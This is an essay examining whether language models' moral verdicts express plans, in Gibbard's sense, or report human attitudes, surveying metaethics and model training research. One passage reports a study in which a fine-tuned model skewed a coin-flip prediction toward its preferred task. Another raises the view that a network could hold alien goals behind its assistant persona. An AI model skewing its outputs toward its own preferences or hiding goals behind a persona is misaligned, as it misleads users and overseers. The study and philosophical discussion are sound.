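# Whether language models' moral verdicts express plans or report human attitudes

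## The question and the background it needs

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral questions as readily as factual ones. Suppose a user asks a model whether it is wrong to read a partner's private messages. The model answers "yes, it is wrong" and adds a few sentences about trust. If a friend gave the same answer in the same words, most people would take it as a sign of how she means to behave. They would expect her to leave her own partner's phone alone, or to think she had done wrong if she didn't. The model's answer is much harder to interpret, and it can be read in at least three ways.

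On the plan reading, the answer expresses a plan. The philosopher Allan Gibbard holds that to judge what one ought to do is to be in a planning state, which settles what to do and guides conduct when the situation comes up. The model has no partner, so most of its plan would concern situations it will never be in. Part of the plan could still apply, for instance when a user gives the model access to a mailbox and asks it to summarize somebody else's letters.

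On the report reading, the answer describes what people think. Most people disapprove of snooping, the model has processed a lot of text in which they say so, and "it is wrong" is short for "people call this wrong". Such a report doesn't commit the speaker to any course of action.

On the detached reading, the model gives a verdict from a point of view it need not share, as a meat-eater does when he tells a vegetarian friend that she shouldn't eat a dish with meat in it. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's published account of the values it wants its model Claude to have, describes something similar. Asked what a tarot card means, Claude may simply explain the card, because the context makes it clear that Claude is answering within the practice of tarot and not claiming that tarot works. "It is wrong" could likewise be an answer given within the practice of ordinary morality.

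The readings differ in what they imply about the model's actions. Suppose the same user connects the model to the partner's account and asks it to go through the inbox. If the earlier answer expressed a plan, that plan should count against doing this. If the answer reported attitudes, it implies nothing about what the model will do. If it was detached, the implication depends on whether the model still speaks and acts from the same point of view. Neither refusal nor compliance would show which reading is right. A model might refuse because of a narrow rule about passwords, and compliance wouldn't rule out a plan, since people often act against their own plans.

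### Describing a norm and accepting one

An anthropologist spends ten years with a tribe in which nobody may speak the name of a dead relative. She learns which nicknames count and when the ban lapses, and when a visiting student is about to say a banned name, she whispers "that's forbidden". Then she flies home and talks about her late father by name. She described the norm correctly without ever accepting it, whereas a member of the tribe who whispers the same words to the student is voicing a rule he lives by.

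Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two speakers, since the anthropologist may well be better than a young member of the tribe at predicting what the elders will condemn. This matters because a lot of the early research on models and morality measured this kind of accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how researchers framed the topic as a prediction problem, asking whether a model can reproduce human moral judgments. The builders of one system, Delphi, trained it on 1.75 million such judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. We would expect a high score on that task both from a good anthropologist of American crowd workers and from somebody who shared their morals.

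People and models can give the same moral verdict but different reasons for it. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and supporting reasons from people and from models on 500 moral cases. The models often agreed with the majority of the human annotators about the verdict, but their reasons gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. This is good evidence against inferring shared grounds from shared verdicts. It can't show whether the models accept any norm, though, because a model could write a reason without accepting it, just as an anthropologist can report a tribe's rules and the reasons for them without accepting either.

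A speaker can also describe herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* illustrates the contrast with a person who can express dislike by saying that she dislikes something or by booing. Only the first is a statement about her, and it is false if she likes the thing. On one version of the report reading, then, the model reports on itself, as if "it is wrong" meant "my training disposes me to call this wrong". That too would be a description, and a system could give it without accepting any norm about private messages.

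Philosophers disagree about whether moral language expresses attitudes or reports them. Expressivism is the view that moral sentences express attitudes for or against things, and that their meaning comes from the states of mind they express. On this view, calling snooping wrong is closer to booing it than to saying that one disapproves of it. Gibbard's plan expressivism takes the attitude to be a kind of planning.

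Cognitivism is the view that moral sentences express beliefs, which can be true or false. Some cognitivists, called error theorists, think that all moral statements are false.

Cognitivists face a slightly different form of the question about the model. Believing that snooping is wrong differs from believing that people call it wrong, which is why it makes sense to say "most people think it's wrong, and they are mistaken". So a cognitivist will ask whether the model has the first belief or only the second. The exception is the subjectivist, a cognitivist who thinks that being right means being approved of by the speaker, her society, or everybody. If wrongness is society's disapproval, then a model that reports this disapproval has made a moral judgment, and the plan reading and the report reading no longer conflict. Plan expressivism is a good starting point for studying machines because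 plans affect conduct, and researchers can look for those effects.

### How a language model comes to speak as it does

Developers make a model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article, a story or a forum thread, and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

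Predicting text well takes more than grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A pre-trained model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To do this, it had to keep track of what each character wanted and knew. Marks and his co-authors call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way personas.

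A model at this stage has no settled answer to the question about private messages. Given the start of a thread on a relationship forum, it may produce a furious reply from one poster and an excuse from the next, since both are plausible. Pre-training invites the report reading because the model is judged only on how well it matches what people write, and it has no conduct for a plan to guide, apart from continuing the text. It does pick up moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which researchers could read moral categories off a model's internal activity, which suggests that learning from text can produce them without explicit moral teaching. But it also covers "moral mimicry", in which a model fits its moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Someone who had only studied other people's norms could have the same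 concepts and tailor their justifications in the same way.

Developers can turn such a model into an assistant with surprisingly little work. They format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model fills in the Assistant's next reply. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 version in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request, so that a helpful reply became the most probable continuation. A verdict from that system is a prediction of what a helpful assistant would say in such a dialogue.

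The second stage is post-training, also called fine-tuning. Developers may train the model on examples of good replies. They may also rate the model's own replies and adjust it so that helpful and accurate ones become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Some developers also work from written principles. Anthropic calls its constitution a crucial part of training. In it, the company says it is less interested in Claude's ethical theorizing than in whether Claude knows "how to actually *be* ethical in a specific context", and acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution.

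A model also receives instructions at the start of a conversation, in a text called the system prompt. A business that builds a product on Claude can use these instructions to give it another name and personality, such as "Aria from TechCorp", and to limit it to certain tasks. They are easy to confuse with training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. The document was not in the system prompt, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training. The published constitution is over 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text), more than ten times the length of that model's published system prompt.

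Training is more likely than a system prompt to produce anything as lasting as a plan, because training changes the model for every conversation, while a system prompt applies only to the conversation it opens. A model's ability to recite moral rules is weak evidence that it has such a plan, since an anthropologist can recite a society's taboos without planning to follow them.

The result is the assistant character, a speaker with a fairly stable manner and a set of professed values. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the longer essay, compares the character to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs we can sensibly discuss even though he isn't real. The developers don't fully control the character, and Anthropic admits that even those who shape it don't fully know who it is.

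### Why fine-tuning reopens the question

If models were only pre-trained, there would be a strong case for reading their moral verdicts as reports of human attitudes. But fine-tuning rewards a model for saying what the developer wants one particular character to say, and for doing what the developer wants that character to do where the model uses tools, rather than for resembling what some person would have written. A model that has learned both to call snooping wrong and to decline to snoop has something in it that bears on its own behavior.

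Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that shows part of this change. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose its task, which would be a harmless probability problem if the coin landed heads and a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The text stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants of the set-up, the fine-tuned model kept favoring the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas the pre-trained model it came from typically gave the two outcomes nearly equal probability. Fine-tuning had therefore done more than teach the Assistant some phrases, because the preference also affected the words written for the user. This still falls well short of a plan, since predicting a convenient coin flip looks more like wishful thinking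 than like deciding what to do.

Training a model on descriptions of a behavior can also lead it to behave that way, whereas the anthropologist doesn't start avoiding a food because she reads that a tribe avoids it. Marks and his co-authors cite a study in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German, though the researchers had never trained it on examples of doing so. *Story Imprinting* (2026) similarly reports that models fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters gave the Assistant some of those characters' traits. So one can't assume that a model uses what it learned from descriptions only to describe.

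Other findings suggest that an assistant's traits come largely from the first stage, pre-training. Researchers can isolate a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, and strengthen the trait by pushing the activity along that direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions taken from early in pre-training still steer the finished assistant, and concluded that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens existing traits. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes a similar hypothesis, that the Assistant is a patchwork of many human speakers and inherits its values from them.

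The Assistant could have learned its moral verdicts from other people without merely reporting theirs. People get most of their morality from parents, friends and books, yet we don't assume that an adult who calls cruelty wrong is reporting her mother's opinion. Whether a verdict is a report depends on the role it plays in the speaker now, and we can't determine that role from the history of the training alone.

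The idea of a character does give the detached reading some support. A novelist who writes a sermon for a fictional priest produces moral verdicts without making them, and a model might do the same. Marks and colleagues lay out a range of views. At one end, the underlying network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask, so the verdict "it is wrong" is the Assistant's and may have no influence on the network. At the other end, the network runs the Assistant the way a computer's operating system runs a program, and has no goals. In that case no one behind the character could be detached from the verdict, and if it expresses anyone's state, it expresses the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues are unsure how far their own account goes, and they expect that much heavier post-training could make models less like characters. "The model's verdict" can therefore mean the network's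 or the character's, and an answer about one may not hold for the other.

### What is being asked

The question is what state, if any, underlies a model's moral verdict. There may be nothing in the system unified or lasting enough to count as either a plan or a belief about people's attitudes. The answer could also vary from model to model, or between a verdict on snooping and a verdict on a dilemma that the model's training did not cover.

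Whether a verdict expresses a plan or reports human attitudes is a separate question from whether it is correct. The anthropologist can correctly report what the tribe forbids even if the tribe is wrong to forbid it. Similarly, a model could express a real plan that is a bad one, or give flawless moral advice that only reports human attitudes. A user who only wants good advice about the messages may not care which the model is doing, but someone about to give it access to a mailbox should.

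Whether the model is conscious is a separate question, and Anthropic professes uncertainty about it in Claude's case. The planning states that Gibbard's view requires are defined by what they settle and what conduct they guide, so one can look for them without first deciding whether the model has subjective experience. Some philosophers think that moral judgment requires feeling, and if they are right, consciousness may be relevant after all.

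## What plan expressivism takes a moral judgment to be

Two people can agree on every fact about a letter, including who wrote it, who would be upset if a stranger read it and how many people disapprove of reading it, and still disagree about whether to read it. G. E. Moore argued about a century ago that such a moral disagreement needn't come from ignorance, bad logic or a failure to understand the words. Moral claims therefore seemed to fall outside natural science, and some philosophers concluded that they describe special, non-natural properties. Gibbard (2006), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, accepts Moore's argument without positing special properties. On his account, the two people disagree about what to do. A biologist could describe them completely, including how they decide, without having to say which of them decided correctly.

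### Accepting a norm and being in its grip

Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, reviews two versions of his theory. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he called the state of mind that a normative statement expresses "accepting a system of norms", and in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he described it as something like having a plan. A norm here is a rule that somebody could put into words, whether or not anyone has.

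In the 1990 book he also distinguished accepting a norm from being in the grip of one. One of his examples was Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and many continued to the highest level even though it distressed them. In a calm conversation, most would presumably have said that one shouldn't torture a stranger just because a scientist says to. In Gibbard's terms, they accepted a norm against doing harm but were in the grip of a norm of cooperating with the person in charge.

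A person shows that she accepts a norm mainly through what she avows and says in discussion. She tends to argue for the norm when people talk freely about what to do, to defend it when challenged, and to bring her other opinions into line with it. A norm's grip on her shows in her behavior, and it can be strong even if she would reject the norm once somebody stated it.

Gibbard thought that accepting a norm involves a tendency to act on it as well as to avow it. Milgram's volunteers are striking because they acted against a norm they accepted. So a model might reliably refuse to open private mail while only in something like the grip of a norm, or argue well for privacy without any tendency to act accordingly.

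### From norms to plans

Daskal (2009) explains in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* that Gibbard's 2003 theory begins by stipulating a concept, "the thing to do". To conclude that something is the thing to do is simply to decide to do it, or to plan to do it if a certain situation arises. Gibbard proposes that the ordinary word "ought" expresses this concept. If a man with a dry throat says that he ought to take a drink, he is expressing a decision to drink.

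Nobody can refute a stipulation, so the theory can be wrong only in its proposal about "ought". The ordinary word might have a function that "the thing to do" lacks, and most objections to the theory are attempts to find one.

Gibbard uses "plan" broadly, for states that settle what to believe and feel as well as what to do. When he says that belief in natural selection is warranted for us but wouldn't have been for David Hume, who died in 1776 and lacked our evidence for it, he is expressing, roughly, a plan to believe in it given our evidence and not given Hume's. In *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), he experiments with treating claims about what words mean as plans for which sentences to accept.

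A decision usually picks one option, but people often think that either of two would be fine. Gibbard accounts for this by dividing decision into two stages. A person first forms preferences among her options. If two tie for best, she then just picks one so that the tie doesn't keep her from acting. Normative judgment belongs to the first stage. To believe that an option is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it, and a person ought to do something when it is okay to do it and not okay not to. Some normative judgments are therefore restrictions on plans, and a person can make them without having settled on a single course of action.

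### Planning for somebody else's situation

Many verdicts are about other people. Gibbard imagines Sherlock Holmes wondering what his landlady, Mrs. Hudson, should do when she is in trouble and they are out of touch. Gibbard's answer, quoted in *Deciding for Others* (Ayars, 2021), is that Holmes can't make the decision for her, but he can work out what to do if he is in her situation. If he judges that she should leave, for example, that judgment is a plan to leave in that situation.

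The plight has to include being Mrs. Hudson. Daskal shows why with an example in which Jeremy and Alice disagree about whether a thirsty man should take a drink. If their plans covered only situations like his, both could plan for Jeremy to drink in such a situation and for Alice not to. They would then agree in all their plans while giving opposite verdicts. But if both plan for the case of being that very man, one plans to drink and the other plans not to, so they have something to disagree about.

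This view implies some odd plans. Gibbard mentions a plan for what to prefer if one is Brutus on the Ides of March. He has suggested that such planning is a rehearsal for life, but Ayars finds it hard to believe that our ancestors gained much from simulating situations they would never face. People also judge what the president of Venezuela or a character in a fantasy novel ought to do. She doesn't think this settles the matter, since people may simply have come to find such planning fascinating. If human verdicts on such remote cases express plans, remoteness alone is no reason to deny that a language model's verdicts do too.

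### From "the thing to do" to moral wrongness

An act can be a thing not to do without being morally wrong, such as wearing a thin coat in January. To get from "not to do" to "morally wrong", Gibbard brings in plans for feelings. Suppose a man feels a flash of resentment when a friend takes a piece of cake he had hoped to have. If he reflects that she had as much right to it as he did, his resentment may subside. Gibbard treats the judgment that the resentment is unwarranted as something like a plan not to feel it in that situation. He admits that this sounds artificial, because nobody chooses what to feel. But feelings respond somewhat to such judgments, much as conduct responds to a plan.

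For Gibbard, to think an act morally wrong, rather than silly or imprudent, is roughly to think that it warrants resentment from others and guilt in the person who did it. Howard Nye persuaded him to add a feeling that comes before the act, a guilt-tinged aversion to doing it.

Gibbard leaves open whether a plan to feel this aversion always goes with a plan, all things considered, not to do the act. This matters for predicting conduct from a moral verdict. A woman might plan to feel guilty about reading her brother's letter and still plan to read it, because she fears that he is in danger. The account also makes it unclear what a speaker with no capacity for guilt or resentment could mean by "wrong".

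### Disagreement in plan and the example of the letter

Jeremy and Alice disagree in plan, which means that nobody could consistently hold both their plans. Gibbard wants to explain moral truth in terms of planning, so he needs to explain what is wrong with inconsistent plans without saying that one of them must be false. In an easy case, such as planning to be both in Berkeley and on top of Mount Kenya today, he can say that one of the plans will fail whatever the planner does. That explanation doesn't cover plans for contingencies that will never arise, such as being Brutus. His more general explanation is that a set of beliefs and plans is inconsistent when it fits no combination of a complete plan for living and a complete way the world might be. He adds that judgments get their content from what they are consistent with.

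A hyperplan is a complete plan of this kind, which specifies the permitted options in every possible situation. In *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, Morton describes the corresponding idealized state of mind, a hyperstate. A person in a hyperstate has consistently extended her present views until she has a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every contingency. Her present views commit her to whatever she would accept in every hyperstate she could reach without changing her mind.

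We can then represent the content of any judgment, factual or moral, as a set of pairs, each made up of a possible world and a hyperplan. The set contains every pair that the judgment doesn't exclude.

A letter lying on a table is either private or not, and people either disapprove of reading private letters or don't, which gives four worlds. A hyperplan has to cover both the case where the letter is private and the case where it isn't. For each case, it permits only reading the letter, only leaving it, or both. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 hyperplans and 4 × 9 = 36 pairs of a world and a hyperplan. A person with no opinions leaves all 36 open. To keep the arithmetic simple, "wrong" here means only that the hyperplan doesn't permit the act, though a fuller model would include plans for guilt and resentment.

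| Judgment | Pairs it keeps | Worlds in those pairs | Hyperplans in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a private letter is wrong | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| People disapprove of reading private letters | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| This letter is private | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Reading this letter is wrong | 12 | 4 | 5 |

"Reading a private letter is wrong" excludes every hyperplan that permits reading when the letter is private. Three hyperplans remain, one for each way of treating letters that aren't private. The judgment excludes none of the four worlds, so it keeps 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of a hyperplan and a world. "People disapprove of reading private letters" excludes two of the four worlds and none of the nine hyperplans, so it keeps 2 × 9 = 18 pairs.

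One judgment entails another if the second keeps every pair that the first keeps. The verdict that reading private letters is wrong and the report that people disapprove of it have six pairs in common. The verdict also keeps six pairs in which reading the letters is wrong but people don't disapprove, and the report also keeps twelve in which people disapprove but reading them is permitted. So neither entails the other, and a person can consistently accept either one and deny the other. A speaker who says "it's wrong" might be expressing the verdict, which keeps twelve pairs, or the report, which keeps eighteen. When a language model says it, the plan reading is that the model expresses the verdict, and the report reading is that it expresses the report.

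Adding the belief that this letter is private to the verdict leaves six pairs, and in all six the hyperplan permits only leaving the letter alone. The speaker is now committed to a verdict on this particular letter, and she needed both a plan and a fact to reach it. Adding the same belief to the report leaves nine pairs, and in six of them the hyperplan permits reading the letter. Someone can therefore know that the letter is private and that people disapprove of reading private letters, and still have to decide whether to read it.

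A conformist might object that, for her, people's disapproval does settle whether reading private letters is permitted. A larger model, where permission could also depend on what people think, would include her hyperplan, which permits reading private letters only where people don't disapprove. She could then reach a verdict from the report that people disapprove, but only because she had that plan.

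Gibbard makes a similar point about a person's trust in her own best judgment. Suppose a father on a riverbank can save either his own daughter or two nearer children who are strangers to him. A woman finds that in ideal conditions for judgment she would say that he ought to save his daughter. This is a fact about her psychology, but she can move from it to "he ought to save his daughter" because calling the conditions ideal amounts to planning to trust the judgments she would make in them. So a speaker who defers to other people's opinions may still be making moral judgments. A model that consults human attitudes before every verdict could likewise be carrying out a plan to go by them.

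### Moral words inside longer sentences

Someone can say "if reading private letters is wrong, then reading this letter is wrong" without being against reading anything. This is difficult for an expressivist, who explains the word "wrong" by the attitude it expresses, because the speaker uses the word without expressing that attitude. An expressivist could reply that "wrong" means something different after "if", but then a person who accepted both the conditional and that reading private letters is wrong couldn't validly conclude that reading this letter is wrong. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach.

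The sets of pairs provide an answer, because the moral clause has the same content wherever it occurs. The conditional excludes only the four pairs in which reading private letters is wrong and reading this letter is not. In each of these, the letter isn't private and the hyperplan permits reading letters that aren't private. Many of the other 32 pairs permit reading private letters, so one can accept the conditional without deciding whether reading private letters is wrong. Somebody who also accepts that it is wrong is left with eight pairs, and reading this letter is wrong in all eight.

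The model also separates states of mind that are easy to confuse. A person who has no view about reading private letters keeps all 36 pairs. A person who judges that reading them is not wrong keeps 24, and one who judges that it would be wrong *not* to read them keeps 12. An expressivist who could describe people only as against reading the letters or not against it would have trouble distinguishing the first two people.

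Critics accept that the model delivers the right entailments, but they doubt that Gibbard is entitled to its assumption that a state of forbidding an act conflicts with a state of permitting it. Ayars reports a common complaint that Gibbard owes an independent account of what makes two states of mind disagree. Daskal thinks that expressivists have answered the Frege-Geach problem. Kurth defends Gibbard on other points but doubts this in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (2014). One can reply on Gibbard's behalf that everybody takes some conflict between states of mind for granted, such as the conflict between believing that the letter is private and believing that it isn't. This seems a fair reply for the simple case of forbidding and permitting, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why attitudes should obey all of ordinary logic.

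### Whether the planning state could be a belief

Philip Pettit, in a 2006 critical notice of *Thinking How to Live*, argued for a cognitivist view of the planning that Gibbard describes. A cognitivist can find encouragement in Gibbard's own work. On his theory, normative judgments have contents, combine logically with factual beliefs, and can be mistaken. He also argues, as Morton explains, that everyone is committed to the claim that being okay supervenes on ordinary facts, whatever they think we ought to do. Two acts, that is, can't differ in whether they are okay unless they also differ factually. If okay acts have some factual property that makes them okay, a cognitivist may say that to judge an act okay is to believe that it has this property. Planning would then be how people form the belief, or what they do once they have it.

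Gibbard's answer depends on distinguishing a concept from the property it picks out. He allows that we can ask what natural qualities being good consists in, but he takes this to be an ethical question that the meaning of "good" doesn't settle. Suppose one person thinks okay acts are those that produce the most pleasure, and another thinks they are those that break no promises. If each used "okay" to mean the property she had in mind, they wouldn't be disagreeing. They can disagree because both are answering the question of what to do.

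That is a good argument against treating "okay" as another name for some factual property. But the state could still be a belief of some kind, and Gibbard often calls normative judgments beliefs himself. He and his opponents still disagree about the order of explanation. Gibbard prefers to begin with decision and preference because we already understand them, whereas his opponents have to explain what "ought" means in some other way. This disagreement may matter less than expected for interpreting a machine, because a cognitivist who accepts the planning story would look for a state that guides conduct, just as Gibbard would.

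### Mistakes that the person who makes them can't see

We sometimes think that someone did the wrong thing even though it made sense for them to do it. Daskal argues that Gibbard can't account for some of these judgments.

Gibbard's example is Socrates, who has to choose between drinking hemlock and fleeing Athens. Suppose that, after the best possible reflection by each of them, Socrates would choose to drink and his wife Xanthippe would choose to flee. When she considers the case of being Socrates, she may conclude that fleeing is the thing to do. She may also think that someone in his position should trust his own best judgment, and so should plan to drink. Gibbard allows her to hold both views and to call his act an innocent mistake. Daskal replies that any reason she has to defer to Socrates about what to plan is equally a reason to defer to him about what to do.

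Kurth defends Gibbard by asking how confident Xanthippe is. If she doubts her ability to judge the case, Daskal is right and her two answers must match. If she is confident, she can still ask what to plan if she came to doubt herself. Her answer rests on a doubt she doesn't have, so it gives her no reason to stop thinking Socrates should flee.

Daskal's other, harder case is Mortis, a psychopath who would prefer to murder even after ideal reflection and who cannot recognize a better adviser than himself. Daskal argues that to plan for the case of being Mortis, we have to plan from within his outlook, which makes murder the thing to do. Plans for guilt and resentment don't help, because an ideally reflective Mortis would see no reason for him to feel guilty or for someone else with the same outlook to resent him. We still want to say that the murder is wrong, so if Daskal is right, "wrong"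 sometimes expresses a judgment that no plan captures.

Kurth accepts that murder is the thing to do if one is Mortis. But our plans also cover whom to trust, and they allow us to disregard a planner whose outlook is monstrous. We can therefore say that Mortis's plan makes sense for him but is still mistaken. We can say this only among ourselves, however, because we would have no common ground with Mortis on which to tell him that he was wrong. Kurth thinks that Gibbard willingly accepts this limit on objectivity, and that objecting to it assumes what the expressivist denies.

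Kurth mentions a simpler reply in a footnote but doesn't rely on it. We can plan now not to murder in the case of being Mortis, even though, as a matter of psychology, we might well plan to murder if we *were* Mortis. People often make plans like this, as when a man plans not to drive home if he is drunk, knowing that he will then want to. Kurth hesitates because Gibbard says little about how to plan for such extreme cases. But the reply avoids conceding that Mortis should murder, and it fits Gibbard's insistence that what we would think under certain conditions is an empirical question, distinct from the question of what to do. Even Daskal thinks that the planning theory handles the vast majority of normative judgments extremely well.

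### Deciding for another person

Ayars raises a different problem about planning for other people's situations. In her example, one friend says that Mary should leave her marriage, and another denies it. On Gibbard's theory, the first friend plans to leave if she is Mary, and the second has a plan that permits her to stay if she is Mary. Ayars objects that each plan concerns only the planner's own conduct, so the friends don't contradict each other, just as they wouldn't if one said "I'm happy" and the other said "I'm not". She adds that a judgment about Mary ought to be about Mary alone, whereas a plan for being Mary is partly about the person who makes it.

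She proposes that to judge that Mary should leave is to decide, for Mary, that Mary leave. Her claim is about what people ought to do all things considered, rather than about moral wrongness in particular. People decide for somebody else whenever one person lets another settle a practical question for her. If such a decision moves anyone to act, it moves Mary, which is why the friend can think that Mary should leave and feel no inclination to help her.

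Gibbard replies to the charge about disagreement by pointing out that nobody can plan over time without placing some trust in her own earlier conclusions. A woman can accept or reject what she decided yesterday, and in a discussion she can do the same with a friend's decision. The two friends propose different answers to the question of what to do in the case of being Mary, and neither could consistently adopt both. Someone who says "I'm happy" isn't proposing anything for her friend to adopt. This reply makes disagreement depend on people being willing to think together. Gibbard accepts that, and Kurth quotes him as saying that discussion of how to live is hostage to people's reactions being sufficiently alike.

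The choice between the two theories affects what would count as evidence about a language model. If Ayars is right, a model that tells a user to leave her marriage might be deciding for her. We would then expect the decision to affect how the model advises her, but the model needn't have any plan for its own conduct.

### Judgments that can't all be acted on

Plans have to be jointly realizable, so it is incoherent to plan to spend spring break in Cancun and also plan to spend it in Paris. Shea argues in *Why Plan-Expressivists Can’t Pick up the Moral Slack* that normative judgments aren't subject to the same demand.

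One of her cases is a problem for Ayars's theory. Bob has promised to visit his lonely great-aunt at her nursing home, which allows her one visitor per weekend. His sister Ann knows that he has booked a luxury getaway and won't go. Bob should visit, but he won't, so Ann should. Both judgments seem right, although Bob and Ann can't both visit. On Ayars's theory, making both judgments means deciding that Bob visit and also deciding that Ann visit, and nobody could coherently decide both. Making Ann's obligation conditional on Bob's not visiting doesn't solve the problem. Once she learns that he isn't going, she should simply visit, and he is still obligated to visit too.

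Gibbard avoids this result because a plan for being Bob and a plan for being Ann are plans for different situations, so they can't clash. But he has trouble with judgments about what Ann and Bob should do jointly. It is false that they should both turn up, so a judgment about what they should do jointly differs from the judgment that each of them should visit. Shea notes that Gibbard gives no analysis of such joint judgments. The obvious extension of his theory would be a plan for being Ann and Bob at once, but no one can be both people.

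Her other case concerns a single person, Claire, whose uncle is in the hospital. Claire can either drive there and visit him, which would be best, or stay home and call him. Whenever she drives to the hospital, she predictably ends up getting a massage at the spa next door, though nothing forces her to.

Philosophers disagree about such cases. Possibilists say that Claire should do whatever belongs to the best course of action open to her, so she should drive there and visit, and it is false that she should stay home and call. Actualists compare each act with what would happen if she didn't do it. Visiting is better than not visiting, so she should visit. But she should also stay home and call, because otherwise she would go for a massage and leave her uncle with nobody to talk to, which is worse. Claire can't do both, so if normative judgments are plans, the actualist is incoherent. This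 is uncomfortable for Gibbard, who says that his theory of moral judgment leaves room for any coherent answer about what is right or wrong.

A defender could say that only one of the actualist's judgments is meant to guide action, but Shea answers that actualists intend both to do so. A more promising reply is that a plan is always relative to a set of options. Claire should visit, given everything she could do, but she should call if we consider only the options left once we assume that she won't visit. The two plans no longer conflict, and people do plan around their own weaknesses this way. Shea accepts that this would make the actualist coherent, but she objects that Gibbard would have to take a side in the dispute between actualists and possibilists before he could say what a plan is. If he adopted the change, a hyperplan would have to specify what is permitted in each situation for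 each set of options we might consider.

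## Whether moral judgment requires motivation or feeling

If Gibbard is right that judging an act wrong involves planning, it is hard to understand a person who calls an act wrong but has never had any inclination to avoid it. We might doubt that she judges it wrong at all. Other philosophers think a person can make a moral judgment without being moved by it. If they are right, a language model could make moral judgments that had no effect on anything it did.

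### The amoralist

Victor reads his flatmate's letters. He can explain why this is wrong, and he judges harder cases, such as a letter addressed to a former tenant, much as his friends do. He is sincere when he says "it's wrong", but he doesn't care, and he feels no reluctance before he opens an envelope and no unease afterwards. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. The nearest real cases may be psychopaths. Frank and Klincewicz's *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (2016) describes them as able to tell right from wrong as other people do, but lacking any motivation to act accordingly.

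Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it. The motivation can be weak, and greed or fear can outweigh it, so internalists can account for ordinary weakness of will. Victor is a problem for them because he has no motivation at all. Externalists deny the necessary connection, so they can say that Victor sincerely judges his own conduct wrong.

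R. M. Hare denied this in *The Language of Morals* (1952), where he took moral judgments to be a kind of prescription. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that moral prescriptions apply to everybody, including the speaker, and that sincerely accepting a command directed at oneself involves obeying it when the occasion arises and one is able to. On this view, Victor doesn't sincerely accept that reading the letters is wrong. Hare explained that people sometimes use a moral word only to say what other people's standards require, as if in inverted commas. Victor means that reading the letters is what people call "wrong". Similarly, a model that lacked any motivation would be reporting human attitudes.

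David Brink, an externalist, replied in the 1980s that an amoralist needn't be following anybody else's opinion. Suppose Victor is convinced that eating meat is wrong but eats it without a qualm, while his friends see nothing wrong with it. When he calls it wrong, he can't be reporting their opinion, because they disagree with him. On Brink's view, people act morally when a moral belief combines with a separate desire, such as the desire to help a friend, and Victor lacks a desire that would move him to act on his belief.

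The meat example damages Hare's diagnosis, though Hare could answer that Victor is applying his friends' standards more consistently than they do. But it doesn't prove that Victor makes moral judgments. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), compares the amoralist to a woman blind from birth who has a device that lets her feel on her skin how surfaces reflect light. She calls all the right things red. Philosophers disagree about whether she has fully mastered the word, given that she can't see red. Both sides accept that she is always right, so her accuracy can't settle the dispute. A model that has learned only from text can also sort scarlet with crimson. If Smith's comparison is fair, a model's accuracy about wrongness can't settle whether it makes moral judgments.

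### Changes of mind and loss of motivation

Smith also argues for internalism. He imagines that he intends to vote for a libertarian party until a discussion convinces him that the values he wanted to promote were mistaken and that he should vote for the social democrats. If he is a good and strong-willed person, he will then be motivated to vote for them. In such people, a change in motivation reliably follows a change in moral judgment.

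Internalists can say that this is part of making a moral judgment. Externalists have to find a desire that the person still has after the discussion and that could produce the new motivation. Smith thinks the only candidate is a desire to do whatever is right, because the person's basic values have changed. He objects that good people care directly about honesty or their children's welfare, and that someone who cared about these things only because they were right would have a moral fetish. A woman who sits with a sick friend only because she wants to do what is right, and has concluded that this is the right thing to do, does seem to be missing something.

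Externalists can reply that a good person may both care directly about other people and have a general desire to do right. If she no longer feels affection for her father, she may visit him only because she thinks she ought to, and this seems to her credit. Her desire to do right might also lead her to care directly about something new once she is convinced that it matters. These replies greatly weaken the charge of fetishism, although the internalist's explanation remains simpler.

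One way to apply Smith's argument to a model is to check whether its conduct in later tasks changes after users argue it out of a verdict. If it does, both an internalist and an externalist could take the change as a sign of moral judgment, though the externalist could add that training may have given the model a general tendency to do whatever it calls right. They would disagree about a model whose conduct stayed the same.

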